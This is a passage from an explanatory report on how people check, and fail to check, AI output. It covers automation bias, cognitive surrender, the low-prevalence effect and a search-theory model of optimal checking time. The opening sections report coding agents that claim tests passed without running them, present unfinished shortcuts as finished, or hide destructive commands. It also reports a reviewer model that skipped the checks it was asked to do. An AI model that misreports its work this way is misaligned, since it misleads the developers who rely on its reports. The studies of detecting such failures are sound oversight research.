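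The shares in the table describe errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may be distributed differently. To find out how common unfaithful claims are in general, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports and compared them with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. The sample doesn't show how many of these claims the developers caught.

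*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), an earlier analysis of 20,574 sessions, has a similar limitation. Inaccurate reports by the agent featured in 23% of the problems that developers raised, but developers would not have raised a false report that they believed.

Yang's and Kraishan's teams used the same collection of sessions, and Tang's team used it for part of their data, so the three studies are not independent. The collection dates from early 2026 and contains sessions that developers chose to make public.

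False reports were much rarer in a small controlled test. For *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software a set of small coding jobs, each with a tempting shortcut that left the job unfinished. In 12 attempts each, most combinations never reported the shortcut as a finished job, and the worst did so twice. Parikh also looked for agents that claimed the tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Most combinations never did any of these, but the worst did one of them in five of 18 runs. Both results may be right, because Parikh looked for a few specific lapses in short jobs with one-line instructions, while Yang's team counted any unsupported claim in reports from real development work.

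After a developer challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and a median of about six minutes of recorded agent activity. An unchallenged claim may do more harm, because the developer's later requests can build on it.

The evidence against these claims is usually in the agent's records, which a developer who reads only the report doesn't see. Yang and colleagues gave the reports and records to GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, and asked it to look for unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had identified. With instructions based on the four categories, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

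### What a diligent reader could have caught

A few errors were visible in the agents' reports. When an agent reported that a to-do list had grown from six items to 14, the user immediately questioned the numbers because the agent had added only four items.

Far more often, the report contained no sign of the error, but a diligent reader could have found it in the finished work. Testing one refund would have exposed the billing defect, and opening the pull request would have shown that the agent's changes were not there. The user could also have checked the price of a youth ticket, but only after realising that the agent had estimated it. Readers of this kind of work need to compare the result itself with what they asked for, not just read the summary carefully.

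Other errors were invisible in both the report and the finished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. The code would look the same either way, so a reader would have to run the tests or search the log. The Django risk was even harder to find, because a developer would have had to repeat the agent's analysis or read the full record. Reading everything that appeared on the agent's screen would not have been enough to recover every fact. Model readers who did so scored 73.6% on Xu's questions.

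Agents could supply most of this information on request. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents that had done the work the same questions, the agents scored 93.6%. Developers may be able to train agents to volunteer such facts, but until they do, the reader has to know what to ask. The adviser could ask her agent whether it had read the lease before it served notice, but a report that notice had gone out would not prompt her to ask.

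## Why do people accept errors they could have caught?

The physicians who sent faulty replies could have reread their patients' messages, and the programmers who missed the billing defect could have tested a refund. There are three main explanations for accepting such errors. People may defer to a machine because they think it is more likely to be right than they are. They may anchor on the first answer they see, whoever or whatever produced it. Or they may decide, often sensibly, that checking isn't worth the effort.

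Suppose the adviser sends out the lease memo with the wrong notice period. If she deferred to the AI, she would have questioned the same memo from a trainee. If she anchored on the memo's figure, she would have made the same mistake with a trainee's memo, but writing down her own answer first might have helped. If she was saving effort, she would check more carefully after a few memos turned out to be wrong. Researchers can therefore tell these explanations apart by changing who supposedly produced an answer, whether and when people see it, or what they gain and learn from checking.

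Many experiments change none of these things. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Sánchez reports that very experienced radiologists also did much worse with wrong suggestions. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided, or whether they would have followed a colleague just as readily.

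In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the contrast with the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment may not mean much. The AI's mark clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgement, but any of the three explanations could account for that.

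### Deference to the machine

Testing whether people defer to machines as such requires keeping the error the same and changing only who supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had.

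The mark of 5 was always wrong, and teachers could easily work out the fair mark by counting, because a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, worth 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while others saw work with one correct answer, worth 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 points among teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. Both percentages describe how far marks were from the fair mark, not how many teachers failed to correct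 the 5.

When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The average gap was 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human one. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, in either direction, as large as the one for harsh marks, although a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh case to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own marks, so the ratings may partly justify those marks. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that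 they deferred to its competence.

The label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. A teacher who left the suggested score of 5 unchanged would be three points out, and even those who thought a colleague had given it were out by an average of 1.38 points when it was too harsh and 1.93 when it was too lenient. Anchoring on the 5 could explain some of this. Some teachers may also have rejected marking by the checklist, since several commented that they consider a student's illness or learning difficulties. No teacher marked the work without seeing a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

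People may also follow a machine because of what it writes rather than because it is a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. In the last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers referred to both only as "an advisor". They told both to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was right. Participants ended up agreeing 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human adviser.

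Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI, but 53% of the people with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. This belief made little difference, as human advisers persuaded 51% of the people who held it and 47% of those who didn't on the final question. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. Its advantage may therefore have come mostly from its arguments. However, only 123 people had human advisers, and the researchers didn't control who believed what, so the belief may still have had a modest effect, which would fit the label's modest effect on the teachers.

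### The pull of an available answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how having an answer available affects people, whether or not the answer is good. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

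When participants had no financial reward for accuracy, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They also rarely said they didn't know when they had AI. The largest drop was from 44% of answers to 3%, in one of the first two experiments. In the other experiments, the share was between 17% and 36% without AI and at most 6% with it. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

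Study 4, the third experiment with rewards, displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask. Among participants who received no reward, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. This effect therefore doesn't require people to seek advice or to feel committed to it because they requested it.

In Study 3, again without a reward, participants who had no AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 32% and got 40% wrong. Those with AI answered 11% correctly, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. The share of wrong answers was therefore 47 percentage points higher with AI. About 30 of these points replaced "I don't know", and about 17 replaced correct answers.

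Someone who has no idea what colour a uniform was isn't necessarily making a mistake by accepting a suggestion. The lost correct answers are more worrying, because they suggest that some people gave up something they knew or could have worked out. But some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. The experiments also didn't compare these results with what happens when a person gives the same wrong answers. They show that having an answer available changes what people do, but not that anchoring alone is responsible.

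Jones's third experiment comes closer to testing whether an answer persuades people by itself. For each participant, the researchers chose the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Participants then either had a conversation with an AI that argued for the wrong answer or read a single line stating, without reasons, that the wrong answer was correct. The single line persuaded 17% of participants, and the conversation persuaded 42%. Given participants' initial confidence, the researchers would have expected about 3% to switch by chance. An unsupported answer can therefore override a confident judgement, but reasons make it much more persuasive.

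Everyone in Jones's experiments answered before seeing the AI's advice, and many still changed their minds, which suggests that anchoring on the first answer they see is not the main problem. In the second experiment, almost nine in ten participants switched to the AI's answer on the last question, which was one they had been unsure about. Being confident in an answer protected people more than just having one. When the AI argued against a correct answer, its estimated chance of success in the researchers' model was 82% if the participant had been 50% confident and 60% if the participant had been 90% confident.

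In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, then reconsidered their ratings after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An overlooked finding is a good reason to look at the scan again, but higher confidence may mean only that the resident felt reassured.

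The studies by Jones's team and of the residents show that answering before seeing the advice is not a complete defence. Neither study randomised whether people answered before or after the advice, so they don't measure how much answering first helps. Readers of AI drafts usually lack even this defence, because they see the model's answer before they write anything. Anchoring could explain why some physicians in Biro's experiment edited a faulty reply but left the error in.

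### Saving effort

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person strategically delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. Their three experiments used short reasoning problems, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. People could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers had set it up to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

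In the first experiment, 359 people worked either alone or with the chatbot available:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. If we treat this as a review of the chatbot's work, they caught about 20% of its errors and wrongly rejected about 7% of its correct answers. People with access to the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

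The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of the answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers, without directly observing how much they thought. Someone who examined the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

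A second experiment found that time pressure did not make people accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, although we would expect it to if people follow AI mainly to save effort. Some participants had 30 seconds for each problem, which lowered their accuracy. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit did make it harder for people to correct the wrong answers they rejected. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure replaced 13.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers with another wrong answer, about eight percentage points more than without time pressure.

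Rewards for accuracy make checking more worthwhile. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed more of its right answers, so they weren't simply distrusting everything. But wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, from 64.2% on the problems they had to do alone to 45.5% on those where the chatbot was wrong.

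This experiment introduced rewards and feedback together, so it can't show which mattered more. Marcoccia's team tested rewards without feedback. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With AI available, the reward raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points in each of three experiments. In Study 3, people offered the reward also asked the AI about fewer questions (4.53 out of six, compared with 5.27 without the reward) and declined to answer more often (8% of the time, compared with 2%). People offered the same reward but no AI declined 41% of the time.

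Following the AI was expensive under these rules. Based on the averages in Study 3, someone without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 36 cents. But participants couldn't know this while answering. The payment rule made it sensible to give any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, so anyone who believed the AI was usually right had good reason to follow it, however much they cared about the money. Rewards can make people try harder, but people may still not know that their source is unreliable.

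Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback on an adviser's accuracy changes how much people rely on it. In each experiment, participants had four conversations that established the adviser's track record, then a fifth that measured how much they still relied on it. In the first experiment, they saw the correct answer after every conversation. The final question was one they had been unsure about. An AI that had been right every time persuaded 95% of participants to change their answer, and one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%, compared with about 40% expected by chance. There were only two possible answers, so participants could have chosen the opposite of what a consistently wrong AI advised. Few seem to have done so, although four errors may not have convinced them that it would be wrong again.

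When the researchers repeated the experiment without feedback, people relied on the AI about equally whatever its track record. The consistently right AI persuaded 90% of them and the consistently wrong one persuaded 89%, even though participants rated the wrong AI as making errors more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the right one).

The third experiment randomly assigned people to feedback and ended with a question on which they were right and very confident. The AI always argued for the wrong answer to this question. The table shows the share of participants who accepted that answer.

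| Form of advice | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement | No | 19% | 16% |

People followed the AI readily from the start and mostly became warier only when they saw evidence of errors. When they got feedback, they became much less willing to follow an AI that had been wrong, but without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference.

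These results support a version of the effort explanation in which people treat following the AI as a reasonable default and revise it when they learn that it works poorly. The default causes trouble when they learn this late or never. The adviser might hear about the wrong notice period months after she sent the memo, when the landlord demands more rent. If the tenant settles the dispute without telling her, she may never hear about it. Until she does, she would have no reason to check the next memo more carefully.

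### When following the AI pays

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong far more often than it usually is. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is generally rational, and say they chose a setting with unreliable advice to study how people respond to it. When they asked stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the six film questions, the models were often right on all but the hardest. We therefore can't use the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% in their study to predict what happens when someone asks a good model an ordinary question.

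Even Shaw and Nave's unreliable chatbot did more good than harm overall. Let *p* be the share of problems on which the chatbot is right. If people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the first experiment, having the chatbot leaves average accuracy unchanged when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8.

This makes *p* about 0.36, so the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right on more than about 36% of the problems. If it were right on 90%, people with access to it would solve about 67% of the problems, compared with 46% without it. The calculation assumes that people would rely on a better chatbot just as much as they relied on this one. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that performs better can be the right choice.

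Trials in clinics have also found large benefits. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised cancers found by screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by about 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors with AI support found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

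People don't always follow good advice, either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians would presumably have done better if they had followed GPT-4 more often. This result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to surrender to AI.

The objection therefore rebuts the claim that people would usually be better off without AI. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a final reader to catch errors, because that reader's job is to deal with the wrong outputs, and the benefit from correct ones doesn't help the reader find them. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave's participants did worse than people who had no chatbot, and the inexperienced readers of brain scans changed correct judgements because of false marks.

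People also don't reliably feel less sure when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave's third experiment measured people's confidence after every problem, and it was about the same whether the chatbot they could consult had a right answer or a wrong one. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but someone who checked only when she felt unsure would have had little warning that the chatbot had misled her.

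A more reliable AI would not necessarily make its remaining errors easier to resist. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test how often people say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct, but Jones's third experiment offers some evidence about what happens after a run of good advice. After feedback showed participants that the AI had been right four times in a row, 67% gave up a correct answer they were very confident in and accepted the AI's wrong one. The AI was told to argue as persuasively as it could, which might make its errors harder to resist than accidental ones. Even so, participants who had seen the AI succeed were about three times as likely to accept the mistake as those who had seen it fail.

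## Do better models make the reader's job easier?

A model that makes fewer errors gives the reader fewer to catch, but errors in the finished work fall at the same rate only if the reader keeps catching the same share of them. If the model's error rate on the adviser's memos drops from 10% to 1% and she still catches 40% of the errors, the share of finished memos with an error falls from 6% to 0.6%. If she stops checking because the new model is so good, it falls only to 1%.

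Her clients are still better off, because the escape rate can never exceed the error rate. The danger is uneven improvement. If the model now handles residential leases almost perfectly but still gets 10% of commercial ones wrong, a reader who stops checking either kind will send out more faulty commercial memos than she used to.

### How reliable current models are

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions, but they fail more often when they have to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. For the top five, the estimated chance of answering every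 variant in a group correctly four times in a row averaged 86%.

These figures don't give the error rate for ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong, which makes current models look worse than they would on a random selection. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and a legal memo has no images. But a memo is much longer than a quiz answer, so it has more places for errors. People working alone without a calculator or search engine got 90.8% of the original questions right, so on a single try the top models now do better than a typical person.

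For a final reader, the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. Someone who checks one answer and finds it correct therefore learns little about how the model will handle a nearly identical question. In about 40% of the failures that an AI judge examined, the answer was close to right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, much as the lease memo answers the usual question about residential leases.

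### How long to check

A reader who knows roughly how often a model is wrong still has to decide how long to spend checking each draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the best checking time using search theory, which Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to work out how much effort to put into a search.

Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, and let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If the reader looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

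1 − exp(−*V*/κ).

When κ is 5, a reader finds 63% of errors in five minutes of checking and 86% in ten. The reader finds fewer in the second five minutes because fewer remain.

An error that the reader finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody *c* minutes later. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is *q* exp(−*V*/κ). Further checking finds such errors at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. She should continue as long as a minute of checking saves more than a minute later, and stop when

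*q* exp(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ = 1.

At that point, the chance of an undetected error has fallen to κ/(*c* − *R*), a threshold that Lijo writes as *q*†. Solving for the time gives

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

If *q* is already below *q*†, checking costs more than it saves and the reader should skip it.

The threshold depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do, but not on how often the model makes them. A reader who follows this rule therefore stops checking at the same remaining risk no matter which model wrote the draft. As long as *q* is above *q*†, her escape rate equals *q*†.

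Suppose it takes the adviser five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. Then κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, and *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. She should check each memo for about 12.3 minutes if the model gets 10% of memos wrong, and for about 0.8 minutes if it gets 1% wrong. The better model saves her more than 11 minutes a memo, but the escape rate is 0.85% in both cases, so her clients receive as many faulty memos as before. Her catch rate drops from 92% to 15%, even though she has chosen the right checking time for each model. Halving the time it takes to find an error, by contrast, would halve the escape rate.

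All this assumes that the reader knows the model's error rate. The table compares her with a reader who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value.

| Model's error rate | Checking time, correct belief | Escape rate, correct belief | Checking time, belief ten times too low | Escape rate, belief ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
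| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | None | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | None | 1% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 10%, the reader who trusts the model too much saves about 12 minutes a memo, including time she no longer spends on repairs. But the extra errors take up about 46 minutes of other people's time, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes a memo. A reader who believed the model was ten times worse than it is would lose only about seven minutes, so too much suspicion wastes less time than too much trust.

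The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case finished sooner and were wrong more often than those who worked without AI, as we would expect if they trusted it too much. Lijo notes that people who judged the model correctly but had little at stake might have done the same. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on that case was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants without AI took about 38 minutes to do the whole case.

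### Where the calculation fails

The constant escape rate depends on the assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reader raises no false alarms. The other assumptions are that she knows the model's error rate, gives other people's losses the same weight as her own, decides in advance how long to check, and reads the whole draft even after finding an error.

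When Lijo replaced the exponential formula with other detection curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changed as the model improved. If the reader stops at the first error she finds, the escape rate is slightly higher with better models: 0.84% at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.60% at 30%. But Lijo proves that, under the other assumptions, the result about over-trust holds for any detection curve: a reader who overrates the model never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through than one who judges it correctly.

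The exponential formula also implies that a patient enough reader will find every error, which is hard to believe after the experiments with spreadsheets and code. If the adviser could never find 30% of the model's errors, she would still check until the risk from the rest fell to 0.85%, so her escape rate would be about 3.8% with the model that gets 10% of memos wrong. With the model that gets 1% wrong, she wouldn't check at all, and the escape rate would be 1%. In this case, a better model would leave fewer errors in the finished work, mainly because it would make fewer of the errors she can't find.

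Real readers may also check less than the calculated optimum. The physicians in Biro's experiment let errors through in about 15% of their replies. Assuming an error takes five minutes to find, that rate would be optimal only if missing an error were as bad as losing about 34 minutes more than a repair takes. With a real patient, missing an emergency could be far worse than that.

Lijo's own test used AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error left in a finished brief as ten hours. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave that rate, none of the 40 finished briefs contained an error. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 drafts, and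 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Across a range of true error rates, the reviewer nearly always checked all nine figures or none, instead of gradually checking more as the rate rose. Looking up all nine figures exposed every error, so the test couldn't show whether the number of missed errors stays constant when some remain hard to find. The test also provides no direct evidence about people.

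### How people respond to a better AI

People seem to adjust their checking roughly as the calculation assumes. Those who described their habits to Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Checking also takes time. Programmers who fixed a silent defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it.

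Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the most direct experiment on whether a better AI makes people check less. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants were good enough at math to deserve an interview. Some worked without AI, and the others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was.

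Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those with the 75% AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that took confidence into account, but not in a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. The AI was an algorithm that predicted ability, so the recruiters weren't checking a written draft. The experiment still suggests that a better AI can make the finished work worse, whereas in Lijo's calculation the work just doesn't improve.

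Readers who don't know how accurate an AI is may be slow to notice when its accuracy changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, half of the third set and none of the last.

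Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also gave a classification before they saw each recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Only 12.5% reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes, although the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings in the last set.

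People sometimes trust machines too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation has found that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants. That would protect them from some errors, but they would also lose some of the benefit. Lijo's over-trusting reader is therefore one possibility among several. Whether readers trust a system too much or too little may depend on what they have heard about it and whether they ever see its errors.

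### Rare errors and polished drafts

In Lijo's calculation, the reader misses more errors because she chooses to check less. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a visual target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same percentages applied to errors in drafts, a fiftyfold fall in the error rate would reduce the escape rate about twelvefold, from 3.5% to 0.3%.

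Radiologists and airport security officers also show the low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, so experience doesn't remove it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings doesn't measurably decline. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give another explanation, that people's minds drift, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

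The effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback made Jones's participants warier of an AI that was usually wrong, but when errors are rare, people mostly learn from feedback that there was nothing to find. Final readers seldom get feedback this quickly, so Caruso and colleagues' average may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

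*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports similar results in data labelling, which is closer to AI work. As the events people were looking for became more common, they missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the events when these made up 10% of cases. But labelling data and searching pictures are different from reading a memo, and these experiments don't show how strongly the effect applies to errors in AI drafts.

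The psychologist Mackworth showed that attention also declines when people monitor something for a long time. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for a related change over months in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. Reviewers approved 30.5% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

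The rise in approvals is only weak evidence that reviewers paid less attention. Their comments became no less varied or technically specific, and the researchers didn't count the defects that reviewers missed. The agents may have improved over the same months, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

Better models also tend to produce work that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something like a document, an app or code. People gave more instructions in these conversations and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

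Anthropic suggests that people may assume work is finished because it looks finished, but it also offers less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The comparison is correlational and doesn't measure missed errors. But unlike the experiments on rare targets, it concerns real output from a language model. It is also relevant to the lease memo, where the adviser would have to notice missing context.

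### When a model needs no reader

If a model's error rate on some task is below *q*†, having a reader check its output takes more time than it saves. The reader may also make the work worse, but Lijo's calculation leaves this out because it assumes no false alarms. The AI in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment was 90% accurate, but the participants who used it were only 81% accurate, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. So would Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the perfect AI, who sometimes overruled it.

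Showing that a model is good enough takes many careful checks. If its error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* independent drafts are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most *q*†, an auditor must check enough drafts that (1 − *q*†)^*k* is no more than 5%, and find them all correct. This takes about 3/*q*† drafts. For the adviser, the exact number is 352, which would take her about eight months at ten memos a week.

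The audit has to be much more thorough than an ordinary reading. If the auditor caught only 40% of errors, as many readers do, the required number of drafts would rise to about 880. A model that meets the adviser's threshold can also fail the audit. With a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, a model would produce 352 drafts without an error only about a quarter of the time.

Lower stakes make the standard easier to meet. In Lijo's test, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote 140 briefs without making an error of its own, which is enough to conclude that its error rate on such briefs is below about 2.1%. Under the costs in the reviewer's instructions, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the reviewer could have skipped it. The adviser, whose threshold is 0.85%, would need more evidence.

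A clean record is evidence only about the kind of task it came from. If all 352 memos were about residential leases, the adviser would learn almost nothing from them about the shop. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that even small changes to a question can matter. A new version of the model would need its own audit. Someone would also have to keep auditing a sample of drafts after the regular checks ended, because otherwise no one would notice if the model got worse at the task.

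## When a user spots an error, does it get corrected?

People who notice an error may still fail to correct it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's study who noticed the estimated ticket price still didn't get the right total, and some physicians in Biro's study edited a faulty reply but left the error in.

A user who finds an error can edit the output or tell the model to fix it. Editing guarantees that the wrong words change, but the user must also find everything else that depends on them. Telling the model to fix the error leaves that search to the model, but the user then has a new draft to check. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors used both methods on AI-written answers to questions from cataract patients in India. Some answers contained fasting instructions that suit general anaesthesia but not local. When an instruction to the model failed, doctors repeated it more explicitly or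 undid the change. *Deep Interaction* (2026) proposes a combination in which the user edits the answer and the model uses the tracked changes to write a corrected version.

### How much an objection helps

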